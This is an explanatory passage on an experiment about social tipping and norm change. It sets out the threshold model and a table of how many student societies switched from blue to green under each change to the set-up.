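In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) measured how much such expectations matter. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most with 20 members, and paired them at random to choose blue or green. There was no network and no fixed minority. Blue paid everyone more at first, but one by one the students' payoffs changed to favour green. Students whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which was larger the more people chose that colour.

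Let $b$ be the extra reward for green, $p$ the largest possible penalty and $q$ the share choosing green. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, the expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2$ for a green player and $pq^2$ for a blue one. Green is then the better choice once

$$q \ge \frac12 - \frac{b}{2p},$$

which is the tipping threshold that Andreoni and colleagues use. It is a best-response threshold like those in the theory, and students who looked only at current payoffs would follow it.

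| Tipping threshold | Change to the basic set-up | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | lower penalty | 5 of 6 |
| 30% | higher reward for green | 6 of 6 |
| 43% | none | 0 of 6 |
| 40% on average | students set the penalty themselves | 1 of 6 |
| 43% | a poll of preferences | 5 of 6 |
| 43% | public information about preferences | 4 of 6 |
| 43% | smaller societies | 3 of 6 |
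| 43% | a reward for early leaders | 3 of 6 |
| 43% | faster feedback | 1 of 6 |

The first four rows support the theory. Societies switched when the threshold was low and usually stayed on blue when it was high, and a threshold model fitted to the data gave the right outcome in 23 of these 24 societies. Andreoni and colleagues report that their model also gives the right outcome for all ten of Centola's groups.

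The poll, however, left every payoff unchanged and still raised the number of societies that switched from none to five out of six. To account for this, the model lets people consider how far their own switch will speed up everyone else's. For someone who expects to bring the change forward by $\gamma$ rounds, the threshold becomes

$$\frac12 - (1+\gamma)\,\frac{b}{2p}.$$

When the payoffs alone give a threshold of 43%, a student who expects to save one round will switch at 36%, and one who expects to save three rounds will switch at 22%. A planner who computes thresholds only from payoffs may therefore choose more seeds than necessary, or overlook that an announcement would get some students to switch with fewer seeds.

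Most students who switched early earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed on blue, even in societies that eventually switched. Rewarding early leaders produced a group of them in all six societies, but three of those societies still never switched, because the reward gave the slightly more reluctant students no reason to follow.
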